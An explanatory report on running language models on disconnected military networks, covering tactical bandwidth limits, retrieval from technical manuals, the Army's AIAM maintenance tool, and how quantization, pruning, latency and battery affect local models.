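# Language Models on Disconnected Military Networks: Testing, Data Provenance and Human Review

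## Why soldiers run language models without a network, and what disconnection takes away

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Most people use one over the internet, sending questions to a large model in a data center and getting answers back. Armed forces use such services for office work, and they now want the same help in places without a dependable connection, such as a motor pool in a training area or a command post on a Pacific island. The usual plan is to put a smaller model on a laptop, a rugged server or a handheld device, together with the manuals and doctrine the unit needs. A model that runs entirely on hardware the unit carries is called a local model.

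These tools look up a repair step, summarize an order or draft a report, and a person decides what to do with the result. US special operations forces already use generative AI "heavily" for work such as allocating resources, according to an official quoted in Defense One's *Smaller, easier, smarter* (2026), but today's tools typically run in the cloud and operators want ones that work beyond the reach of networks. Col. Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI projects for the Army's command and control programs, says in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) that storage and computing are almost unlimited at headquarters level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story."

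### Tactical networks and their limits

A tactical network is the radio network that units carry into the field. Its handheld sets, vehicle radios and satellite terminals move, run on limited power, and have few fixed towers or cables to support them. *White paper* (2026), on what defense can adopt from civilian research, lists conditions that civilian networks rarely face together: active jamming, a mix of mobile equipment, traffic of very different urgency, and attacks on the systems that manage the network. Engineers call a network in this state disconnected, intermittent and low-bandwidth (DIL). The longer form, DDIL, adds "denied" or "degraded" and means much the same, though the exact words vary between documents.

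Links drop for several reasons. Most tactical radio works at very high and ultrahigh frequencies, which need something close to a line of sight, so a ridge or enough distance breaks the link. An enemy can also jam those frequencies. *Resiliency by Retrograded Communication* (2020) describes a decade of Russian and Chinese work on such jamming. It also describes growing electromagnetic, physical and cyber threats to the satellites that would otherwise carry traffic over the horizon. A unit may also switch off its own transmitters so that an enemy cannot locate them. *TACTICS* (2015) notes that during radio silence no program can count on its data arriving.

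Even when a link holds, its data rate can vary enormously. A mobile network at company level or below can carry data at up to 1 megabit per second alongside voice, according to *Evolving Military Broadband Wireless Communication Systems* (2024). High-frequency (HF) radio reaches much farther. A Brazilian paper, *Enlaces de rádio de longa distância utilizando a banda de HF* (2021), gives about 1 kilobit per second for a 600-kilometer link in a standard channel, and more than 100 kilobits per second for military sets that use wider channels. The times below show what those rates mean for a language model. They assume that the link runs at its full rate, with no errors and no other traffic, so real times would be longer.

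| Link | Rate | A 500-character question | A 50-megabyte manual | A 2-gigabyte model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard HF channel | 1 kbit/s | 4 seconds | 4.6 days | 6 months |
| Wideband military HF | 100 kbit/s | under 1 second | 67 minutes | 44 hours |
| Mobile company-level radio | 1 Mbit/s | under 1 second | 7 minutes | 4.4 hours |

Even the worst of these links can carry a typed question, and long delays need not prevent it. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) reports that a drone-control system tested over a military radio had delays roughly a hundred times those of Wi-Fi, but the connection was stable and lost few messages. Low bandwidth is therefore a weak argument for a local model if the soldier only wants a short written answer. A stronger argument is that the link may be absent, or too dangerous to use,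 when the soldier needs to ask. Bandwidth matters more for downloading new manuals and model files, and for video calls to an expert.

### How a model answers from a manual

A trained language model has a fixed set of numbers, called parameters, that encode patterns from its training text. To answer a question, the program splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. This requires only a parameter file and a processor, so it works without a network. But no step checks the output against facts, so the same process that produces a correct answer can also produce a hallucination, a fluent statement that the model's sources do not support.

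A general-purpose model may also have learned little about a particular army generator, and nothing about last month's change to its manual. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) deals with this by handing the model the relevant pages along with the question:

1. Before the device leaves for the field, software splits the documents into passages, often a few paragraphs long.
2. A second, smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers, an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores them in an index.
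3. When a soldier types "generator cranks but won't start", the same small model turns the question into an embedding, and the software finds the passages whose numbers lie closest to it. The match can succeed even if the manual uses none of the soldier's words.
4. The software places those passages in front of the language model, together with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

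The documents and their index form the device's reference library. Because the library is separate from the model, a unit can replace a manual without retraining anything. According to *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026), this is often the only practical way to keep a disconnected assistant current. The paper also notes that retrieval reduces hallucination without eliminating it. The search can return a passage about the wrong variant of a machine, or the model can misread a correct passage.

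### Five degrees of disconnection

"Offline" can describe anything from a laptop that syncs every evening to a computer that never connects to a network. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis divide these situations into five regimes.

| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How updates arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband | In the cloud, or partly there | Continuously, from the provider |
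| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but delay or privacy favors local computing | On site, with the cloud as fallback | Frequent synchronization |
| C2, offline-capable | Periodic | Entirely on site | At scheduled synchronization |
| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way link | Entirely on site | Signed files, over approved channels or media |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | Entirely on site | By hand, after verification |

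The paper presents the scheme as its own proposal, not as a standard. The scheme doesn't strictly rank connectivity, since C0 and C1 may have the same link and differ only in where the model runs. It is useful for its last column and what that column implies. As a unit moves from C0 toward C4, the main danger shifts from interception of data on the network to tampering with the updates, the removable media or the machine itself. The library also becomes more outdated, because corrections arrive only when someone brings them.

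Because of jamming, a company that planned for C1 may be in C2 by noon, or in C3 for a week, with equipment and habits suited to a better link. Placing a military program in the scheme requires inferring from what its owners have published, which is often little. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran their tests on a Raspberry Pi 5 (a cheap single-board computer) that they cut off from any network, which approximates C4 in the laboratory.

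### The Army's maintenance assistant

The US Army's Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance tool, AIAM, is a useful case because the Army has written about it repeatedly and because soldiers must make repairs wherever they are. The Army's Communications-Electronics Command began it nearly two years before October 2026, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*. By that October, the command had digitized 200 to 250 technical manuals and had heard back from about 4,000 users. A Taiwanese news summary, 商傳媒's *美陸軍導入 AI 輔助維護系統 加速裝備修繕提升妥善率* (2026), puts the goal at about 7,500 manuals and reports that the set for one version of the Abrams tank fills seven volumes and thousands of pages.

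*CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers* (Chmielewski, 2026) lists five workflows in AIAM: General Query, Operation, Maintenance, Troubleshooting, and Preventive Maintenance Checks and Services. The last is the routine inspection that soldiers carry out on their vehicles and equipment. AIAM presents the items due at each interval and fills in an editable version of the Army's inspection form. In the troubleshooting workflow, a soldier identifies the equipment and describes the fault, in words as rough as "screen broke", and the tool finds the matching manual and offers diagnostic steps.

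The tool is the first of three stages of support. If it cannot solve the problem, it passes the ticket to a Logistics Assistance Representative, a civilian expert who can see the ticket's full history and tries to fix the fault remotely. If that fails, an expert comes in person. The developers are also working on a shortcut called Battleshort, for soldiers in combat who have no time for a guided dialogue. It skips the AI stage, sends the ticket straight to the remote expert and clearly indicates how serious the situation is.

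Another feature sends information in the opposite direction, from soldiers to the people who write the manuals. An internal dashboard, Insights, uses a language model to rank the problems that users flag, the most important of which are errors and omissions in the technical manuals. Chmielewski expects it to help the Army correct mistakes that have been in manuals for decades.

That expectation is hard to reconcile with the same article's claim that human oversight keeps AIAM "100 percent accurate". The claim appears in a passage about adding new manuals, so it may refer more to faithful copying than to the answers soldiers receive. The article gives no test questions, graders or error counts to support either reading. Even a tool that quotes its manuals perfectly will repeat any errors in the passages it quotes.

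The Army's account of an earlier trial also omits the share of correct answers. Chmielewski and Murphy (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance tool undergoes successful unit testing*, describe six days in which a support battalion used AIAM on three systems, including a mobile power source. The soldiers' feedback was "overwhelmingly positive", and the developers fixed the bugs they noticed within 24 hours and added 22 features. This is evidence that soldiers liked the tool and that its developers responded to them. Col. Cory Armstead, of the command's logistics center, was more candid with Lawrence about the first versions, which he said produced "a lot of hallucinations" until the team made the AI navigate the digitized publications and pull answers directly from them. That description fits RAG, but Armstead gave no rate of fabrication before or after the change.

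### What goes when the link drops

Published accounts describe AIAM as a connected tool. Soldiers open it as a web application on a phone, tablet or laptop, and 商傳媒 describes it as a cloud system. Chmielewski (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance making strides in FY26* that AIAM's developers moved it onto Vantage, the Army's central data platform, in early 2026. Without a connection, a soldier would therefore lose the whole tool and go back to paper. The Army still trains maintainers on paper manuals as a backup, as its regulations require.

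Suppose instead that the Army put a model and the digitized manuals on a laptop in the maintenance tent. The soldier could still ask questions but would not have access to four other things.

The first loss is access to stronger models, because a laptop cannot hold the largest ones and their makers mostly keep them on servers. How much this matters depends on the task. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 historical battle scenarios. Small models meant for portable hardware broke the laws of war at rates approaching 70 percent, while the best closed models largely complied. Choosing a course of action in battle is far harder than finding a repair step in a supplied passage, so that figure is weak evidence about maintenance. It still suggests that a unit should not assume its laptop can do everything the headquarters model can.

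Disconnection also cuts soldiers off from the remote expert, which may be the greater loss. *CECOM ILSC transforms in contact to support the Army* (Abuhantash, Armstead and colleagues, 2025) describes the second stage of AIAM's support as a consultation over "conventional communication methods". In practice this increasingly means video. Army medical technicians, for example, diagnose faulty equipment over Microsoft Teams, according to the U.S. Army's *Army medical maintenance facilities modernize with AI, telemaintenance to support future fight*. The third stage, a visit from a technician, is slow in the Pacific. *Army Eyes Artificial Intelligence and Teleconferencing For Equipment Repairs* (2026) quotes an official on the region's small, isolated island chains, where repairs to a broken diagnostic machine cannot wait days for a technician to fly in. Battleshort is the part of the design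 most vulnerable to disconnection. It serves soldiers in combat, where jamming and radio silence are most likely, and without a link it can only put a ticket in a queue. A voice call may survive where video fails, since even a standard HF channel carries speech, and the expert can then talk a soldier through a repair without seeing it.

The manuals on a device stop updating when it disconnects. If Insights turns up a wrong torque value in March and the Army corrects it in April, a laptop that last synchronized in February will keep giving the old value, worded as confidently as its other answers. The soldier can't tell from the answer that it may be out of date unless the software displays the date of its library.

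Central monitoring is the least visible loss. Chmielewski (2026) explains in *CECOM ILSC brings its AI innovation to Soldiers and stakeholders* that remote experts and supervisors can look through the logged history of each piece of equipment while AIAM is connected. The connection also lets developers see which complaints recur across units. Ten disconnected laptops could give ten crews the same wrong instruction, and no one could connect the cases until the devices synchronized. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis argue that unsupported answers are most dangerous offline because users cannot cross-check them. That is a little too strong for maintenance, since a crew can check an answer if it has the paper manual and enough time.

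### What forces had fielded by late 2026

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website, is the most widely available American service and is at the connected end (C0), as is AIAM in its published form. It offers military and civilian staff commercial models for sensitive but unclassified work. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the department added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok in August 2026, alongside the Google Gemini models already there.

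Special Operations Command Pacific plans something closer to C1. Its chief technical officer, Bala Selvam, and Amazon's cloud business designed small computing nodes that each support a battalion, in place of larger ones that cover a division of 20,000 or more. The command is interested in them because of the distances involved. Indo-Pacific Command, which directs US forces across the region, has its second-largest data center 9,000 miles from its Hawaii headquarters, according to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI*. The original design assumed that connectivity would last up to the point of conflict and that most of the models' work would happen in Amazon's cloud. Amazon's Joshua Hobgood said the designers later realized that smaller models could deliver results on the nodes themselves. The article gives no measurements from a node in use or of how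 one performs after losing its connection to the cloud.

The Marine Corps' Project Dynamis is to evaluate software from the company Ditto that joins radios, phones and drones into a local network with no central server, so that nearby devices can keep sharing data when the cloud is unreachable. The software does not include a language model, but it would keep a local one supplied with data from neighboring devices. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* reports that Marine Corps documents describe earlier project trials with communications "degraded or denied", but that details are scarce on whether the testers ever cut off the cloud itself.

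Fully offline products exist, but the evidence for them comes mostly from their vendors. The Edlore AI-Server is a rugged computer for a cart, toolbox or light vehicle that holds technical manuals, 3D models and an assistant for maintenance questions. NCMS's *Deployable Offline AI/ML Servers for Zero-Connectivity Environments with Interactive 3D Maintenance*, an undated product description, puts it at technology readiness level 6 (a prototype shown to work in a relevant environment) and reports that prototypes are at Air Force sites for evaluation. The server would count as C2 or C3, depending on how new manuals reach it. The description claims "measurable reductions in repair time" but gives no measurements. Bridge Defense (2026) announced a five-year, $99.7 million contract to build deployable AI computers for US Special Operations Command. The contract is good evidence of demand, but not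 of how well any model runs on those computers.

The Army's plans go further than its published results. The U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* describes a "model armory" within Project ARIA, from which soldiers could request models ready for use in denied environments. That would be C2, with soldiers fetching a model while they have a link and running it after they lose it. The Army's acting chief information officer said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New Army acting CIO pushes AI from enterprise to tactical edge* that office deployments are easier, and that the challenge is getting the same capability to the front. In 2025 the service's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, spoke of "eventually" running models on soldiers' phones, smart glasses and vehicles, according to Defense One's *The Army wants AI to aid in vehicle repairs*.

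Outside the United States, the Brazilian Air Force has run a pilot. Ditto reports experiments with Nordic forces, but those concern its network software, and the company is the only source. In Finland, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) examined which military uses could be built from commercial cloud services. Summarizing and drafting looked immediately feasible, but Johansson and Riihonen had severe concerns about cloud access and operational security. They also describe a NATO research group, IST-207, that is evaluating military uses for commercial models while watching for hallucination and political bias. Armed forces do not announce everything they field, so this short list is weak evidence about what other countries have.

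## Choosing the task, the model and the device

A unit that wants a local model should start with the task. Many questions that soldiers ask in the field don't need a language model, and the rest vary in how good a model they need. The model then largely determines how much memory the device needs, how long the soldier waits for an answer and how fast the battery runs down.

### Screening a task

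Three questions sort most tasks:

1. What does a wrong answer cost? It may waste ten minutes, damage an engine or kill a patient.
2. Can the user check the answer on the spot, with the time, skill and documents at hand?
3. Would plain search do? Plain search finds the relevant passage and displays it, and the user reads it. It can return the wrong page, but it can't invent a sentence.

The unit should use search if search is enough, because a model adds a step that can fail. If search isn't enough, a model is reasonable where the user can check the answer or where a mistake would have minor consequences. Where a mistake could have serious consequences and nobody can check the answer in time, the answer should come from an approved checklist or a trained person.

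| Task | Cost of a wrong answer | Can the user check it? | Would search do? | Reasonable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque value | Damaged part, or a wheel that works loose | Yes, by reading the page | Yes | Search that displays the page |
| Radio configuration | Lost time, or a link that works but is insecure | Partly: the link comes up or it doesn't | Partly: it finds the correct settings but not the error | Model or file-comparison program, with the correct settings supplied |
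| Casualty treatment step | Injury or death | Rarely in time | Often, for a standard step | Checklist or search first, with a model for longer care |
| Draft order | High if issued unread, low as a draft | Yes, given time, though omissions are hard to spot | No | Model drafts, staff check against the plan |

A model that retypes a torque value from a table can at best match the table. The remaining risk is using the table for the wrong machine, which software can reduce before anyone types a question. At the National Training Center, according to Chmielewski, soldiers using AIAM pulled the equipment's details from the vehicle's data plate before they began a session.

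The casualty case is harder because "treatment" covers both applying a tourniquet in the first minute and caring for a burn patient who still hasn't been evacuated on the second day. A model is too slow to help with the tourniquet but may help with the burn. *On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments* (Tran, 2026) describes Field Care GPT, a prolonged-care assistant that runs offline on a laptop and draws on 29 military medical documents. Six expert referees judged its answers to 14 questions on wounds, burns, crush injuries and similar cases. On average, they found 95.2 percent of the answers acceptable, and an answer took 48 seconds.

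If every referee graded every answer, that average corresponds to 80 of 84 judgments. The referees objected to the wording of two answers and to the order of the responses. Order can matter a great deal in casualty care, where a medic normally stops massive bleeding first. Tran co-invented the tool, and 14 questions are too few to reveal a rare but lethal error. The team has since begun a formal study with 200 prompts.

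A draft order passes the screen because search can't write one and a staff officer reads it before anyone acts on it. That check depends on how carefully the officer reads. The officer can spot a wrong grid reference on the map, but a missing instruction is harder to catch because nothing on the page shows that it was left out.

### Search against a model on an Army truck manual

In *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Lukens, Bishof and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a model improves on search. They used a public 1998 operator's manual for the Army's light medium tactical vehicles, a family of trucks. The manual lists 224 malfunctions, or fault codes, in 22 systems such as the engine and the electrics. GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short complaints of the kind a driver might make, each based on a fault code and the manual's text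 about it. For example, "truck feels sluggish and struggles to accelerate" stood for "low engine power".

The team first asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, to suggest faults in its own words. Without the manual, 94 percent of its suggestions matched no fault code. With retrieved passages, 77 to 79 percent still matched none. The paper calls these figures hallucination rates, but many of the suggestions were sensible. For example, when a driver reported a lot of water from the air tanks, the model proposed worn drain valves, which are a possible cause, whereas the manual's code describes the symptom. The setup did not specify whether to give causes or symptoms.

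In the second test, the model had to choose from the manual's list of codes. Each method returned a short list of candidates, five in the published examples, and scored a hit if the right code was among them. The three RAG versions differed in how the team prepared the manual.

| Method | Right fault code | Right system | Seconds per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 86.3% | 95.7% | 117 |
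| Model alone | 69.6% | 87.0% | 301 |
| RAG, raw text | 64.3% | 87.3% | 323 |
| RAG, cleaned text | 62.3% | 91.3% | 334 |
| RAG, text organized by fault code | 57.3% | 90.7% | 334 |

Search alone was the most accurate and the fastest method. Adding retrieval to the model (RAG) made it worse at finding the code, and tidier text made it worse still. In 16.7 percent of cases, which Lukens and colleagues label "RAG adds noise", search and the unaided model both succeeded while most of the RAG versions failed.

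They don't establish why, but their figures suggest an explanation. The unaided model already had the list of codes and only had to match each complaint to one. Retrieval added more text, much of it about neighboring faults with similar names. These passages may have come from the right chapter but drawn the model toward the wrong entry in it, which would explain why the RAG versions were slightly better than the unaided model at naming the system but worse at naming the code.

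The model did better than search in some cases. Search succeeded when the driver's words resembled the manual's, as with "cab does not raise" and "Cab Will Not Raise". For "temperature gauge rises into the red zone", search returned codes about temperature indicators, while the model correctly chose "Engine Overheats". At least one of the five methods found the right code in 96 percent of cases. A tool could therefore display search results first and list a model's suggestions separately, although the soldier would need more time to work through a longer list.

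The study has two serious limits. GPT-3.5 was weak even by 2025 standards, and a current model might be better at ignoring irrelevant passages. The complaints were also synthetic. GPT-4.1 wrote them with access to the manual's text, so they probably echo its wording more than a tired driver's complaints would, which favors search. But the manual was public and had probably been in GPT-3.5's training data, which favors the unaided model. The 86 percent figure may not hold for real complaints, but the comparison is easy to repeat. Any unit buying a RAG tool for fault-finding can run the same questions through the tool's search component alone.

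### A trial in which a model saved time

Finding an error in a radio or network configuration requires comparing the settings in use with the correct ones, rather than looking up an answer in a document. *Artificial Intelligence for Tactical Network Troubleshooting* (Jaimes and Mendez, 2025), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes a trial of this task for the Marine Corps. Some teams had a language model that had been given the correct baseline configurations, and control teams worked without AI. The teams with the model established their network in half the time, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

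The task passes the screen well, since the Marines could see whether the network came up. It also matters that the model was given the correct settings and did not have to recall them. But the control teams had no AI help, so the trial doesn't show whether an ordinary file-comparison program, which lists every line that differs, would have saved as much time.

The model also depended on a network connection, because it ran on NIPRGPT, a chat service on the military's unclassified network. *MARADMIN 496/24* (2024), the Headquarters Marine Corps message that announced the service to Marines, called it experimental, warned of incorrect results and required a person to review every output. A team still trying to establish its first link may be unable to reach such a service. That is a good argument for a local model, but the trial didn't test one.

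### How much memory a model needs

Computers usually store each parameter of a full-precision model as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead cuts this to 3.5 gigabytes. Only the 4-bit version will fit alongside other software on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Real sizes are larger than the simple arithmetic gives, especially at 4 bits. *K2-Horizon*, the technical report on a family of open models, gives one reason. In a 4-bit version for Apple computers, the developers kept the more sensitive parts of the model at 8 or 16 bits. The program also needs working memory while it runs. The table compares the simple arithmetic with sizes from *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) and, for the 9-billion-parameter model, from *Evaluating Local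 Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026).

| Model | Precision | Arithmetic | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 16 bits | 140 GB | 148.2 GB |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 4 bits | 35 GB | 53.6 GB |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 16 bits | 60 GB | 61.8 GB |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 4 bits | 15 GB | 20.5 GB |
| A 9-billion-parameter model | 4 bits | 4.5 GB | about 6.5 GB |

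The 4-bit models took roughly 1.4 to 1.5 times what the arithmetic predicts. On that basis a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 5 gigabytes.

Part of the working memory grows with the length of the conversation, because the program stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written. Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters has 28 layers, and each layer stores 512 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, the model needs about 29 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 13,500 tokens therefore takes nearly 0.4 gigabytes, on top of the 0.75 gigabytes for the model's 4-bit parameters. Larger models usually store more per token. A device that has enough memory to load a model can still run out when a soldier pastes in a long plan.

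### Quantization and accuracy

Quantization reduces the number of bits used to store each parameter from 16 to 8, 4 or fewer. Four bits can represent only 16 values. The software divides the parameters into small groups, picks a scale that covers each group's range, and rounds every parameter to the nearest of the 16 values on that scale. If a group runs from -0.8 to 0.7, the values are 0.1 apart, and a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Each error is small, but the model combines billions of rounded numbers, and the errors sometimes change which token is most likely.

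Large models lose less performance than small ones when their weights are stored in fewer bits. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports average scores on seven general tests before and after conversion to GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. In the common 4-bit version, the 32-billion-parameter model's average score did not drop. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.1 points, the 3.7-billion 6.9 and the 0.9-billion 5.3. With 5 bits or more, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed within 0.4 points of the original.

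A larger model at 4 bits is often a better use of memory than a smaller one at 16 bits. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, a 9-billion-parameter model completed 80.0 percent of tasks at 4 bits and 81.3 percent at 16 bits. The 4-bit version was more accurate, smaller and faster than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

Performance can collapse below 4 bits. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) found that 4-bit programming models with 1.5 billion parameters or more lost less than 3 points, but one 3-bit file of a 3-billion-parameter model solved only 7 of 542 tasks. *Performance Trade-offs of Optimizing Small Language Models for E-Commerce* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model trained for a single job. Its accuracy was 0.99 at 5 bits and 0.60 at 3 bits. At 4 bits, it was 0.99 with the GPTQ method and 0.89 with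 GGUF.

A model can also be less accurate at 8 bits than at 4. Most 8-bit versions in *Towards Green AI* (2026) stayed within 2.5 percent of full accuracy, but in the Finnish health-record study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 95.3 percent to 65.1 percent at 8 bits, while its 4-bit version scored 92.1 percent. A related model fell from 94.8 percent to 11.2 percent at 8 bits. A buyer has to test the exact file that will go on the device, because the number of bits isn't enough to infer its quality.

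Compression can also change individual answers while average accuracy stays nearly the same. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which 5 to 13.6 percent of answers switched between right and wrong after quantization, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. A unit that checked 50 important questions on the original model should check them again on the compressed one.

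### Rare facts and refusals

Many facts about military equipment rarely appear in training text, and compression is more likely to damage a model's recall of these than of common facts. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how compression affects factual recall in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The overall loss was modest, and 8-bit versions performed about as well as the originals. Losses were generally larger for kinds of fact that the full model recalled less reliably, and for the smaller model within a family.

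The loss can be hard to notice. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that models of up to about 2 billion parameters, once compressed below 4 bits, still used rare words fluently but could no longer define them. A technician might take correct jargon as a sign of competence. The paper recommends assuming that such models have lost this knowledge until tests show otherwise. It also warns that some 2-bit files are unusable but not marked as such, and suggests a quick check with 100 common words. These results are another reason for a maintenance tool to take facts from the supplied manual rather than the model's memory.

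Compression can also change which requests a model refuses as unsafe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven combinations used GPTQ or AWQ, two 4-bit methods that run sample text through the model to decide how to round the model's weights. In seven of those eleven, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary text held steady or improved. Refusals barely changed in GGUF files at 5 bits or more, but one in six 4-bit GGUF files failed the paper's safety screen.

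GPTQ was the better 4-bit method in the e-commerce study but among the worst in Kadadekar's, so neither test can replace the other. Kadadekar used language models as judges, but a second judge agreed with the first on 90 percent of a large sample and did not reclassify any of the dangerous cases.

Commercial models can refuse ordinary questions about weapons or wounds as harmful, so a military buyer might welcome fewer refusals. But rounding doesn't remove refusals selectively, and a model that now answers a legitimate question about demolition may also answer a request that the force wanted it to decline. A developer who wants different refusals should train for them and then test the compressed file.

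### Pruning

Pruning removes parameters from a model. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, each of which passes its results to the next. Depth pruning deletes whole blocks, which saves memory and time on any hardware. Other methods remove single parameters or parts of each block. Developers usually retrain the model briefly after pruning to restore lost performance.

Without that repair, pruning severely damages small models. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, pruned four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. After they removed two of the 16 blocks from one Llama model, it could not call software functions correctly, and it kept only 6 percent of its original score for structured output and 43 percent for following instructions. None of the four models kept more than 7 percent of its original score in mathematics or function calling.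 Those losses would matter for an assistant that fills in a form or queries a parts database.

Refusals and general knowledge seemed to survive better partly because a model can score well on those tests by guessing. After a correction for chance, the models kept 29 to 64 percent of their safety score, and one kept none of its measured knowledge. Retraining restored much of the lost ability. The pruned Llama model recovered to about 83 percent of its original performance on average after training on a million tokens. Dhoka and colleagues also found that retraining for longer on an even mix of examples worked at least as well as using carefully planned mixtures, once they counted the resources used for planning.

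*Constrained Edge AI Deployment* (2025), a military communications conference paper on disconnected networks, compared two ways to do this retraining on a pruned 7-billion-parameter model. One trained the model on questions with correct answers. The other trained it to imitate the unpruned model's outputs, which requires no answer key, and worked as well or better. The second method would suit a force with many documents and few questions with known answers, but the paper tested the models only on commonsense questions.

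Pruning and quantization also affect refusals differently. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that handle images and text, a 4-bit format largely preserved coherent refusals, while pruning degraded them sharply once it removed between 30 and 50 percent of the parameters. Quantization is the better first choice for most units. Ready-made quantized files exist for many models, and a 4-bit version cuts memory by well over half. Pruning makes more sense for a developer who can retrain and retest the model.

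### How far small models trail the best ones

How far a local model trails the strongest models depends on the task and on how large a model the device can run. EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes offline assistants for military users, trained a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model on 1.6 million military records. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) report that the model matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on most of the company's own military tests. Those tests used questions close to the training material, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so the result describes only the 2025 gap on familiar work. The small models' results on the laws of war in *WARBENCH* suggest that the gap is wider on less familiar work.

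Size still affects performance among models that a unit could carry. In the October 2026 data-engineering study, a newer 27-billion-parameter model completed 93.3 percent of tasks, while the 9-billion-parameter model completed 81.3 percent. Both ran on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Open-weight models vary widely in size. *K2-Horizon* covers models from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, and the largest needs about 188 gigabytes at 4 bits, not counting working memory. An open-weight model reported to have nearly caught up with the best closed ones may therefore be one that only a server can run. A unit should use its own questions to compare the best cloud model with the compressed model that fits its device.

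### How long an answer takes

A model first reads the whole input, many tokens at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the processor calculates. It then writes the answer one token at a time. The processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new token, so writing is much slower than reading, and its speed depends mainly on the speed of the memory.

FitzGerald and colleagues measured how fast gpt-oss-20b, the model on which EdgeRunner 20B is based, processes input and generates output. They estimated that an average query has 10,890 input tokens (2,000 of retrieved passages, 1,000 of standing instructions and 7,890 from earlier in the conversation) and 2,625 output tokens. On a MacBook Air M3, the model processes 365 input tokens per second and generates 23 output tokens per second, so an average query takes 10,890 ÷ 365 + 2,625 ÷ 23, or about 144 seconds.

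| Device | Reading the input | Writing the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air M3 | 30 s | 114 s | 144 s |
| MacBook Pro M4 Max | 7 s | 28 s | 34 s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | 1 s | 10 s | 11 s |

FitzGerald and colleagues consider laptop speeds "fast enough for most use cases". That is true for drafting an order, but two and a half minutes is a long wait for soldiers under fire with a broken vehicle. The wait may also be longer in practice, because the benchmark used a short input and models generate text more slowly as a conversation grows.

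The unit can shorten the wait without new hardware. The 2,625 output tokens include the reasoning the model writes before its answer, so a lower reasoning setting saves time. A first question needs only about 3,000 input tokens because there is no earlier conversation. The MacBook Air would take about 17 seconds to answer it in 200 tokens with no reasoning, and search alone is faster still.

Faster portable hardware tends to be heavier. One rugged workstation aimed partly at military users weighs 9.8 kilograms, although its three screens account for some of that (Khullar, 2026, *Durabook Z14I-DX3 rugged mobile workstation folds three screens*).

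### Battery and heat

Speed tests often end within a few seconds, before the device warms up. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters 20 times in a row on four devices, with one second between runs.

| Device | Sustained speed (tokens per second) | Slowdown from its peak | Battery used in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with Nvidia RTX 4050 | 132 | Little | 12% |
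| iPhone 16 Pro | 24 | 41.5% | 5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 10 | 15% | 7% |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H accelerator | 7 | None | Not on battery |

The iPhone had begun to slow by the third run. Phones have no fans, so the operating system slows the chip to keep the case from overheating. The Samsung phone slowed less, but only with its screen off and with software settings chosen to limit heat. With those settings, the first word took about 90 seconds to appear. All four devices ran with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which is too small for EdgeRunner's average query.

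At the rate Tummalapalli and colleagues measured, the laptop would last roughly 46 minutes on a full charge, well short of the two to three hours they project for continuous use. Twenty answers, with pauses, took about five and a half minutes and used 12 percent of the battery. A battery gauge is imprecise over such a short test, but a planner should assume the shorter time until the unit has measured its own device. A 20-billion-parameter model would probably drain the battery faster.

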